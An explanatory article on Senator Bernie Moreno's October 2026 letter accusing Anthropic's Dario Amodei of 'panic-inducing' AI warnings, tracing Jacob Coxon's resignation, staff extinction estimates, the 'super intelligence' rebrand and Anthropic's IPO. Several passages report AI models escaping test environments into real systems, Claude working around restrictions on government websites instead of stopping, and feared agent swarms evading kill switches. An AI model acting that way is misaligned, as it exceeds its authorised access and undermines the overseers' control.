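# Senator Bernie Moreno's letter calling Dario Amodei's AI warnings "panic-inducing" (October 2026)

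## Who are Moreno and Amodei, and what led up to the letter?

On Monday 5 October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, and accused him of an "alarmist approach" to AI. Amodei and two researchers, one still at Anthropic and one who had just resigned, had publicly warned that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Moreno called these warnings "panic-inducing commentary". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Stan (2026) reported that day in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Moreno wanted to know how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction.

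The letter came four weeks into an argument in Washington that began with the resignation. Six days before the letter, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and Moreno used that term throughout.

### Bernie Moreno

Moreno was a businessman before he entered politics. His family left Bogotá, Colombia, for the United States soon after his birth in 1967, and he grew up in Florida. He earned a business degree from the University of Michigan in 1989, according to Legilist's *Bernie Moreno*, a short congressional biography. In 2005 he moved to Ohio, where he ran several car dealerships, mostly around Cleveland. In the late 2010s he moved into companies working on blockchain, the shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies.

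Grabien's *PERSON*, a profile on a media-clipping site, also covers Moreno's two runs for the Senate. He withdrew from the 2022 race before the Republican primary. In 2024 he narrowly beat Sherrod Brown, the three-term Democratic incumbent. The site wtfvote.us, which compiles election results and voting records, gives Moreno 50.1% of the vote and a margin of 3.6 points. He took office on 3 January 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Bernie Moreno* lists his term as ending in January 2031. He was therefore not on the ballot in the November 2026 midterms, though his party's majorities in both chambers were at stake.

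Moreno sits on four Senate committees, according to FastDemocracy's *Bernie Moreno*: Budget; Commerce, Science and Transportation; Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs; and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. His letter to Anthropic about AI and an IPO fell well within the work of two of them. The Commerce Committee, led by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, oversees the Commerce Department, which employs the government's AI safety researchers. The Banking Committee oversees the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews a company's filings before it sells shares to the public.

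### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei and several other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's chief rival. Both companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Amodei had been warning about AI long before September 2026. *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the news site Axios, noted that he was among numerous people who had given its reporters such warnings for years. It said the warnings are poorly received because, when a company talks of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Critics who suspect marketing think the company exaggerates the danger to make its product sound powerful and attract investors. Those who suspect hypocrisy take the warning at face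 value and ask why the company carries on. Moreno's question about investors is closer to the charge of hypocrisy.

Axios also noted in the companies' defence that their staff work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. That is a fair reason to listen to them, but it also means that a senator has few ways to check what they say.

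### September 2026

Washington was already uneasy before anyone resigned. Over the summer, roughly a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. PBS reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

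Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure under which it operates, not fake. He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private, a claim that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted at length. If Coxon was right about that, the public had been hearing a mild version of insiders' fears, whereas Moreno's letter rests on the view that the public warnings were too alarming.

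Coxon expected people to suspect a stunt. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This is fairly strong evidence that Coxon himself was not talking up the share price, but it has no bearing on the motives of colleagues who stayed and kept their shares.

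Some of those colleagues spoke up within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems act as their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years. Hubinger's reply probably did more than the resignation to make the affair Anthropic's problem, because it is harder for a company to disown the current head of a safety team than a junior employee who is leaving after four months.

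Coxon's post had 115 million views when Axios interviewed him the next day, and Axios soon put the figure at 142 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observed that others had said similar things before and asked why Coxon's version spread when so many had not. Axios credited tone and timing. Until then, much of the public's anger about AI had concerned visible harms such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills, and data centers. Most people found the technology itself only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, but Coxon told them that its builders were afraid of it.

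Members of Congress reacted within a day or two. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens who called for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Their ideas had little in common. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pushed a bipartisan bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a select committee. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session.

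Some lawmakers in both parties were unpersuaded. The senior Democrat on one House committee shared Moreno's impatience with talk of doom. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Amodei agreed that the danger was real and, by 12 September, within five days of Coxon's post, had also called for the industry to "pace" AI development, his word for deliberately slowing the most advanced work without a general pause. Some lawmakers to his left were already calling this insufficient, and Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported additional demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Trump had said on 10 September that he had no such fears, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

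Congress had almost no time to act on any of this. When Solender wrote, the House had four working days left before the elections, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a bill about data centers. Speaker Mike Johnson had given no sign of wanting anything broader. So the subject came up in the midterm campaign largely as promises about the next Congress. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said that AI should be among Democrats' top priorities in 2027 and that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. According to Axios, the AI companies' worst case was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections. These accounts describe politicians and executives, and don't show how much voters cared. But they explain why a Republican senator might see an AI executive's warnings as a political problem as well as a technical opinion.

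### "Super intelligence" and superintelligence

On Tuesday 29 September Trump signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had proposed the name a week earlier at the United Nations General Assembly, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for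 a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

The order changes only the name, defining SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. The legal definitions stay the same until Congress acts, as the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* to readers who run compliance programs.

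The government has relabelled older AI programs as "SI". *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the new government website SI.gov, lists the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to scientific research, as the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. The Genesis Mission began in November 2025, ten months before anyone in government used the term. The site also calls a July 2025 policy of exporting American chips and models "the American SI Stack".

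A nearly identical word, "superintelligence", already had a meaning among AI developers. It usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. One technology executive she quoted defined it as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field". Coxon used the word in this sense when he wrote of a race to superintelligence, as did Sanders when he proposed a ban. Under the administration's definition, that ban would cover every chatbot and spam filter in the country.

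Even careful writers such as Dickey and Giella spelled the government's new term as one word, "superintelligence", which removes the only visible difference between the two terms. Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had already called anyone who did not use the new name "the enemy".

Moreno's letter uses "SI" as the administration does, to mean AI in general. His complaint about the effect of Amodei's remarks on the "public SI discourse" concerns the public debate about AI, including products that people already use. The same meaning applies where he reports Amodei's views on the odds of SI going badly. A reader who took "SI" to mean superintelligence would think Amodei had been talking only about a far more powerful future machine. Moreno chose the term himself, since an order to executive agencies does not bind a senator, and that choice alone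 aligned him with the president.

### The week before the letter

A few days before Moreno's letter, Amodei was on cordial enough terms with the White House. Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) followed a summit there with technology executives, who signed what Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, described as a separate accord on SI. Trump posted the signature page, which carried his own name and those of six industry figures, including Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Amodei.

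By then, Anthropic was close to its initial public offering (IPO). It had issued its prospectus, a document that a company must file and give to investors before an IPO, with information including the risks to its business. Stan noted that Anthropic listed action by the US government as one of those risks. Moreno expected trading in the shares to begin as early as that month.

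## What did the letter say, and what did it ask for?

Moreno complained that Amodei was frightening the public about AI while inviting the same public to buy shares in Anthropic. He made no request about the shares, but asked Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and defend against AI threats.

### Publication

Moreno sent the letter on 5 October and posted it as a PDF on his Senate website the same day. Axios reported it first, and by late that evening Stan had covered it for The Next Web, with links to the PDF and the Axios report. The date 6 October also appears because Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases from Washington, sent out Moreno's announcement of the letter that day.

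Stan's article quotes the charges against Amodei and the passage on investors. 李's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, summarises the Axios report in Chinese and paraphrases the request.

### The case against Amodei

Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and cited four statements, only two of which were Amodei's. The other two were Coxon's line about "gambling with our lives" and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger wrote in the same reply, Common Dreams reported, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Amodei's statements were a remark to CNN that he agrees with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him" and an estimate of a 25% chance of SI going "really, really badly".

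Moreno's case depends on the CNN remark. Coxon had already left Anthropic and publicly turned against it, so without that remark Moreno would have been asking Amodei to answer for one of his critics. Hubinger still worked for Amodei but had given a personal estimate. The remark let Moreno treat all three men as holding roughly the same position, though the words he quoted don't show which of Coxon's claims Amodei accepts.

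Moreno drew a conclusion about Amodei's character, writing, "Your instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse." *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quoted the line later that month. In the passages that Stan and Curi quote, Moreno objects to the effect of Amodei's public warnings. Although "alarmist" implies exaggeration, he doesn't argue there that 10% or 25% is too high, or accuse Amodei of lying.

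According to Stan, Moreno complained that Americans who heard this "panic-inducing commentary" were not learning how AI could also protect them from the same dangers. "Panic-inducing" describes public remarks about AI, not Claude or Anthropic's prospectus.

The Next Web put the phrase in a headline, where it reads more like a finding that Amodei had caused a panic. The quoted passages of Moreno's letter contain no evidence of a panic. Dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action in September, which Moreno could have cited, but they were reacting to Coxon's post, and Amodei's call to pace development came afterwards.

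### The passage on investors

Moreno told Amodei that he did not understand how he could ask Americans to "invest their hard-earned savings" in Anthropic while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He wrote that investors were discussing a valuation (the total price of the company) close to $2 trillion, or about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That implies revenue of a little under $50 billion a year. People who pay 42 times revenue are counting on many years of growth, so the figure sharpens the contrast with a safety researcher's warning about the next ten years.

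Trading began on 19 November, more than six weeks after the letter, though Moreno had said it could begin in October. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put the valuation a quarter below the one he had mentioned. Neither difference counts for much against him, since he was passing on what investors were discussing and gave October only as a possibility. Amodei's warnings did not stop people from buying the shares. The sale was the largest on record, and AP noted that it went ahead despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods.

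Moreno's press office led with this part of the letter. It headlined its news release "Moreno Blasts Anthropic CEO for Hypocritical Approach to Super Intelligence" and opened by attacking the "hypocrisy" of an IPO that would tie "millions of Americans' hard earned dollars" to the company's success.

Hypocrisy and alarmism are different charges, and each weakens the other. If Amodei is exaggerating the danger, investors have less to fear than he suggests, so the share sale is less troubling. If he is right about the risk, the sale is harder to defend, but he has good reason to keep warning people. Moreno could point out this tension without choosing between the charges, but his remedy addresses only alarmism, because a chief executive could talk more about AI's benefits and still sell shares while believing there was a 25% chance of disaster.

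### National security and the request

The rest of Moreno's argument concerned China and national security. He wrote that focusing on worst-case outcomes could crowd out other matters. His request suggests he meant the technology's benefits and its value for defence. According to 李's paraphrase, he also wrote that dealing with the risks of frontier AI does not mean pausing development or giving up America's technological lead.

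In that last point, Moreno accepted that frontier AI carries risks that someone has to deal with, whereas Trump had said in September that he had no fears of the kind Coxon described. The point also puts Moreno closer to Amodei than the letter's tone suggests, because Amodei had not proposed a general pause either. The two men could reasonably disagree about whether pacing would make the United States lose its lead.

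Moreno urged Amodei to put more emphasis on three things:

- how SI could improve the lives of Americans;
- how it could strengthen US national security;
- how it could help defend against AI threats.

The third item follows from the "panic-inducing" sentence, since it is a request for what Moreno said was missing. Amodei could do all three without withdrawing any warnings. He could say at the same event that AI will help protect computer networks and that it has a 25% chance of going very badly. 李 also describes Moreno as warning Amodei against remarks that create panic. This goes further than the three requests, because Amodei could comply only by saying less about the dangers or describing them differently. 李 mentions no request to retract the 25% figure, delay the IPO or change the prospectus.

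Moreno does not seem to have demanded an answer, either. "I do not understand how you can" invites an explanation, but 李's summary includes no list of questions, no deadline, and no threat of a hearing, subpoena or bill. Other members of Congress sent more demanding letters that month. On the same Monday, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the industry's influence on AI policy, and asked for answers by 19 October. When Warren wrote to Amodei about the IPO on 27 October, she gave him until 3 November to respond, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*. Moreno's letter served mainly as a public rebuke, and he published it with a news release.

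### Replies and later statements

Neither 李 nor Curi mentions a reply to Moreno from Anthropic or Amodei. Curi's omission is more telling, because Curi wrote 19 days after the letter and quoted Moreno's complaint in an article that included Anthropic's answers to other complaints from Washington. Administration officials were angry that Amodei had attended the White House gathering in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews. It also defended its position on state AI laws.

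Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Amodei on 10 August with questions about cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic responded two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called that response insufficient, saying that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. If Amodei carried on as before after Moreno's letter, Moreno could complain again, but he could not point to an unanswered question or a missing document.

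Moreno's only further comment on the letter in this coverage is his news release. Curi quoted him from the letter, while Senators John Curtis of Utah and Chris Murphy of Connecticut spoke to Axios directly. By the time of Curi's article, Moreno could have made a more concrete complaint. Anthropic told US officials about the government-website incidents on Thursday 8 October, three days after his letter, and published an account the following evening. One official told Axios that the company had been "hiding the ball". Moreno could hardly have raised this in his letter, and Curi does not report him raising it afterwards.

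On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei had again publicly asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier AI company. Terry added that the proposals had been coolly received outside Anthropic.

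## Which statements did Moreno attack, and did he represent them fairly?

Moreno quoted the four statements closely enough that none of the speakers could disown them, but he represented their combined meaning less fairly. The two lines about people dying came from Coxon and Hubinger, while Amodei's two statements mention neither death nor extinction. In the passages Stan reports, Moreno also omits what each man said about remedies or the limits of his own estimate, details that show the three men hold rather different positions.

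### Coxon: "gambling with our lives"

Coxon used the phrase in the first of seven X posts announcing his resignation on 8 September, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling. Moreno cited the accusation as an example of commentary that he thought Amodei should answer for, which is odd, since Amodei did not write it and was one of its targets.

The later posts contain most of the argument. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Coxon added that a private company should not start the last stage of that race on its own authority, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

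Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. The ban is a partial but weak answer because it doesn't specify who would impose it or what would have to happen before it ended.

Coxon's most frightening sentence, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, was a claim about what the people building AI "earnestly believe", as Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Two Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", which is good evidence that the belief is common inside the company but much weaker evidence that it is true.

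Five days later, Coxon gave a fuller and somewhat calmer version on NBC's *Meet the Press*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that he expected AI capabilities to become "quite scary" within six months to a year. He spoke of future systems that could hack, design new biological weapons and control drones or robots better than any human. He also thought a kill switch would probably still work on many of today's systems, but warned that a swarm of AI agents spreading across the internet might escape one. Moreno had three weeks to take account of this interview, but he used the four-word phrase from the first post.

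### Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade

Of the four statements, only Hubinger's gives a probability of extinction. He wrote "we" when he described the belief that AI could kill all humans, but "I personally think" when he gave the figure. In an OPB broadcast interview, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar blurred this distinction by paraphrasing Anthropic staff as holding that "we think" there is a more than 10% chance of extinction. Moreno correctly attributed the figure to Hubinger alone.

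Moreno still left out two of Hubinger's statements, one that makes the estimate more worrying and one that makes it less so. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". He also judged current models to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). A reader of the letter could easily think Hubinger meant the chatbot on their phone, when he was concerned about systems that developers may build during the next ten years.

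If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years would mean a risk of about 1.05% a year. If *p* is the chance of extinction in any one year, the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and setting that equal to 0.9 gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10). The result is slightly more than 1% because extinction can happen in a given year only if it hasn't happened already.

Hubinger almost certainly did not have a constant rate in mind. Someone who thinks today's models are low-risk but expects a total above 10% must put most of the danger in the later years. Hubinger also wrote of the next ten years, while Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, a little over four years away. At a constant 1.05% a year, the risk to the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%, and it would be lower if the danger rises over time. Hubinger's statement that "Jacob is correct" therefore supports Coxon's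 general claim better than it supports his date.

### Amodei on CNN: agreeing with Coxon

Amodei spoke to CNN on 13 September. Moreno quoted him as agreeing with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him", while paddo gives the sentence as "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The two versions mean the same thing, so Moreno's argument doesn't depend on which is exact.

The best evidence of how much of Coxon's case Amodei was accepting is his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before. In it, he raised two worries that match Coxon's. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and progress accelerates until people can no longer control it. Amodei wrote that this was under way, "including at Anthropic". The other is an attack in which hundreds of autonomous AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI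 models and datasets for other developers.

Coxon and Amodei disagreed on remedies. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon objected to private companies making such decisions by themselves. Paddo reads Amodei's plan as having Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Paddo concludes that Amodei "agreed with the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite", and that he gave up nothing by agreeing.

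That is too harsh, because a chief executive takes a risk when he tells a national audience that a hostile former employee is mostly right, and Moreno's letter is an example. Still, paddo is correct about where the agreement stops. It is also hard to believe that Amodei accepted Coxon's central accusation. Anthropic officially responded to the resignation by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and a company that accepted it was gambling with people's lives would not ordinarily say that.

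Moreno's most serious omission is that he quoted the CNN remark but not the essay. Quoting the essay would have required him to concede that Amodei, like him, opposed halting development.

Moreno would also have found a better target in the essay, where Amodei wrote that he worried such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Amodei meant a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This warning is in his own words, gives a timeframe, and is more specific than anything in Moreno's list. The summary above CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* made it sound more certain. It had Amodei cautioning that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months", which omits the longer end of his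 range and the fact that he had described it as a worry.

### Amodei's 25%

Amodei appears to have given this figure at an Axios event in September 2025, about a year before the letter. If so, it is much older than the other three statements, which all date from one week in September 2026. Moreno presented it as Amodei's current view. It may be, but an estimate that old would be weak evidence of what he thinks now, because he wrote in his essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026.

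Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of different things, so the higher number doesn't show that Amodei is more pessimistic. Hubinger's is the chance that every human dies within ten years. Amodei's is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include extinction but also disasters that most people would survive, and it has no reported time limit.

The difference in outcomes alone prevents a comparison without more information. If someone puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and thinks one in five such outcomes would be extinction, their extinction estimate is 5%, half of Hubinger's minimum. If they think half would be extinction, it is 12.5%. Amodei's quoted words do not show which is closer to his view.

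The time period matters just as much. At the constant rate of 1.05% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 25% after about 27 years. Two people who agree completely about the yearly risk could therefore say 10% and 25%, because one is thinking of the next decade and the other of a working lifetime. Neither figure supports the other, and adding them would be meaningless.

In his passage on investors, Moreno treated Amodei as the one warning Americans of their extinction. Of the four statements Moreno quoted, only the one by Hubinger, Amodei's employee, explicitly mentions extinction, so Moreno attributed Hubinger's warning to Amodei. This is fairer as a description of Amodei's own views, because in May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Moreno could have cited that statement instead.

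### Did Amodei fail to say how AI can help?

Moreno complained that Americans were not hearing how AI could protect them. This is wrong if it means that Amodei talks only about danger.

On a podcast from the World Economic Forum, Amodei said that AI would help cure cancer and help people understand the universe, and might help eradicate tropical diseases. He then immediately turned to "immense and grave risks". He typically pairs benefits with risks in this order. Fortune (2025) described an emotional interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025, in which Amodei was angry at being called a doomer and explained why he wanted the benefits of AI to arrive. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he dismissed the idea of a logical proof that AI can never be safe as "gobbledegook". He was equally rude about business leaders who treat every safety concern as an attempt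 to control the industry.

Amodei has also spent a good deal of time on safeguards. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay he published in January 2026, discusses the main risks of continued progress. Frazier (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, evaluated it as a set of policy recommendations and thought its principles for guarding against the worst outcomes could lead to a "more reasoned, evidence-driven approach" by state and federal governments. That assessment suggests the essay was not an attempt to cause panic.

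Amodei's view of how much safety measures should slow AI has changed, though. In an interview reproduced in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he looked for measures that would slow the technology only slightly or not at all. He compared this to accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% and using the difference to "buy insurance" against the risks. In June 2026 he told Good Morning America that a pause would work only if every relevant AI developer agreed, including those in rival countries, and outsiders could verify it. He thought people "should be willing to at least try".

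By September Amodei was asking for more, writing that slowing down might give developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that if developers used that time to improve alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Moreno did not mention that even Amodei's starkest public statement included a way to reduce the danger.

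Moreno's complaint is harder to dismiss if it is narrowed to his question about how AI itself could serve as a defence, for instance by finding weaknesses in computer networks before attackers do. Insurance, alignment research and a slower pace are defences against AI, so they don't answer that question. A listener who knew Amodei only from the weekend of 12 and 13 September would have heard a great deal about swarms of hostile agents and the need to slow down, and rather little about defensive agents. Moreno's point therefore has some force as criticism of that weekend, but much less as a description of what Amodei has said over several years.

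### Is "alarmist" a fair word?

An alarmist exaggerates a danger or spreads more fear than the evidence justifies. Accurately describing a real danger is not alarmist, even if it frightens people, so whether Moreno's charge is right depends on how strong the evidence is.

The evidence that AI systems sometimes escape human control is now quite good, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The company disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in July. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what Claude did on government and other websites. Anthropic reported that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and called the impact minimal.

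The October disclosure strengthens Amodei's general point that developers do not fully control what their models do. But the harm was small, so his critics can fairly say that the worst things Anthropic's models are known to have done are very far from killing anyone.

The most useful number for judging Amodei's warnings would be how many times in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off computing environment it was supposed to stay in. That number is missing, and Casar included it among the questions he said Anthropic had failed to address. The warnings would look overdone if such incidents were rare and becoming rarer, and restrained if they were frequent and rising. Anthropic is best placed to provide the count, and Amodei has a strong reason to publish it if he wants the public to take his warnings seriously.

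For incidents like these to lead to extinction, future systems would have to become far more capable, their makers would have to fail to control them, and the failure would have to be so complete that nobody could recover from it. The 2026 incidents are relevant to whether developers can control their systems, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a loss of control would kill everyone.

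Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI becoming powerful enough within ten years is 80%, the chance that developers then lose control is 50%, and the chance that this leads to extinction is 25%. Multiplying these gives 10%. If the last figure is 5% instead, the result is 2%, although the parts for which there is evidence have not changed. People who agree about every incident so far can therefore still differ fivefold in their estimates of the chance of extinction.

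The best argument that such estimates have no sound basis is that there are no past AI extinctions from which to work out a rate, whereas insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Forecasters also could not learn from an extinction they failed to predict, because it would kill them. paddo, who takes Coxon's warning seriously, still calls Hubinger's figure "a belief, not a measurement".

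Some prominent figures go further and reject the fear itself. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded", according to a 1 October story listed on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. Fortune reported on 21 September that Jensen Huang of Nvidia called it "irresponsible" for AI leaders to scare the public with "doomsday narratives" and suspected them of ulterior motives. Huang sells the chips AI runs on, so he has his own interest in the public staying calm.

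The lack of a sound basis counts against LeCun's confidence as well as Hubinger's, because if nobody can measure the chance of extinction, nobody can show that it is zero. Amodei has acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, cited that admission and, as her title indicates, thought he should have gone further. Ignorance on that scale is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it doesn't justify worrying less about the risk.

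Agreement among AI insiders is weaker evidence for the warnings than it seems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that this was "a time that calls for extreme caution", and Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Amodei that development should slow down. Their agreement matters because they work for a rival company. But Anthropic attracts researchers who already worry about AI. Ramkumar told OPB that Coxon himself had moved there because of its reputation for safety. When people choose an employer partly because they share its fears, their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation.

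Several people who follow the subject closely have instead accused Amodei of not being blunt enough. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei's January essay spoke of "autonomy" where it should have said "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". He called this "a major weakness" because it gave people who did not want to listen an easy excuse not to. Amodei has since become blunter. In an interview on 13 September, he said that the industry had lied about the risks "for too long", a remark that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* used as its headline.

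On this evidence, "panic-inducing" fits some of the four statements better than others. Coxon's phrase is deliberately alarming, and he gave no probability that anyone could examine. Hubinger could not derive his number from data, but he labelled it as his own opinion and admitted that his employer had no assured solution, which is more candid than alarmists usually are. Amodei's CNN remark is mild. His 25% figure is too vague to count as an exaggeration, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong.

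Amodei's warning about a botnet is the most open to the charge of inducing panic, but Moreno did not cite it. Amodei gave a timeframe of six to twelve months, which points to a date between March and September 2027. He wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, so if none tries, his claim will be neither confirmed nor refuted. But security researchers can measure how well AI agents break into computers and spread between them, so by the autumn of 2027 they should be able to tell whether he was roughly right or badly wrong about the speed of progress.

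## Can a company sell shares while warning that its product could kill people?

Yes, and US securities law comes close to requiring the warning from any company that takes the danger seriously. Moreno told Amodei that he could not understand doing both, but did not say what was wrong with it. He could have meant that the shares were a bad investment, that Anthropic was misleading buyers, or that nobody should raise money for something so dangerous. Anthropic has good answers to the first two complaints, but a much weaker one to the third.

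### Are the shares a bad investment?

The possibility of extinction is a poor reason to avoid Anthropic's shares in particular. If everyone dies, supermarket shares, government bonds, houses and cash will become worthless too, so an investor who sells Anthropic shares to buy one of those is no better protected.

If an asset is worth *V* when humanity survives, and the chance of extinction is *p*, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*V*. With *p* at 10%, a $100 share is worth $90 and a $50 share is worth $45, so the first is still worth twice as much as the second. The factor (1 − *p*) applies to every asset, so it cancels out of any comparison between them.

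The effect depends somewhat on when profits arrive. At a constant risk of about 1% a year, profits due next year lose 1% of their expected value and profits due in ten years lose about 10%. Anthropic's buyers are paying mostly for distant profits, so its shares should lose somewhat more value than those of a company that pays out most of its earnings now. But the same is true of any fast-growing company, and of a ten-year government bond. Someone who took the risk seriously would have a reason to save less and spend more, however they invested their savings.

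Disasters that most people would survive affect investors differently, because they could ruin Anthropic without ruining other companies. Suppose a share is worth $100 if nothing goes wrong, and there is a 10% chance that the government orders the company's best models off the market, which would cut the value to $40. The share's expected value falls to $94, while a supermarket's shares need not fall. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" may therefore matter more to a buyer than Hubinger's extinction estimate, since Amodei's figure could include outcomes in which courts, regulators and stock markets still exist.

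Earlier in 2026, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, after the company dismissed White House concerns that users could get around the model's guardrails. Semafor wrote that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public when a key product isn't on the market.

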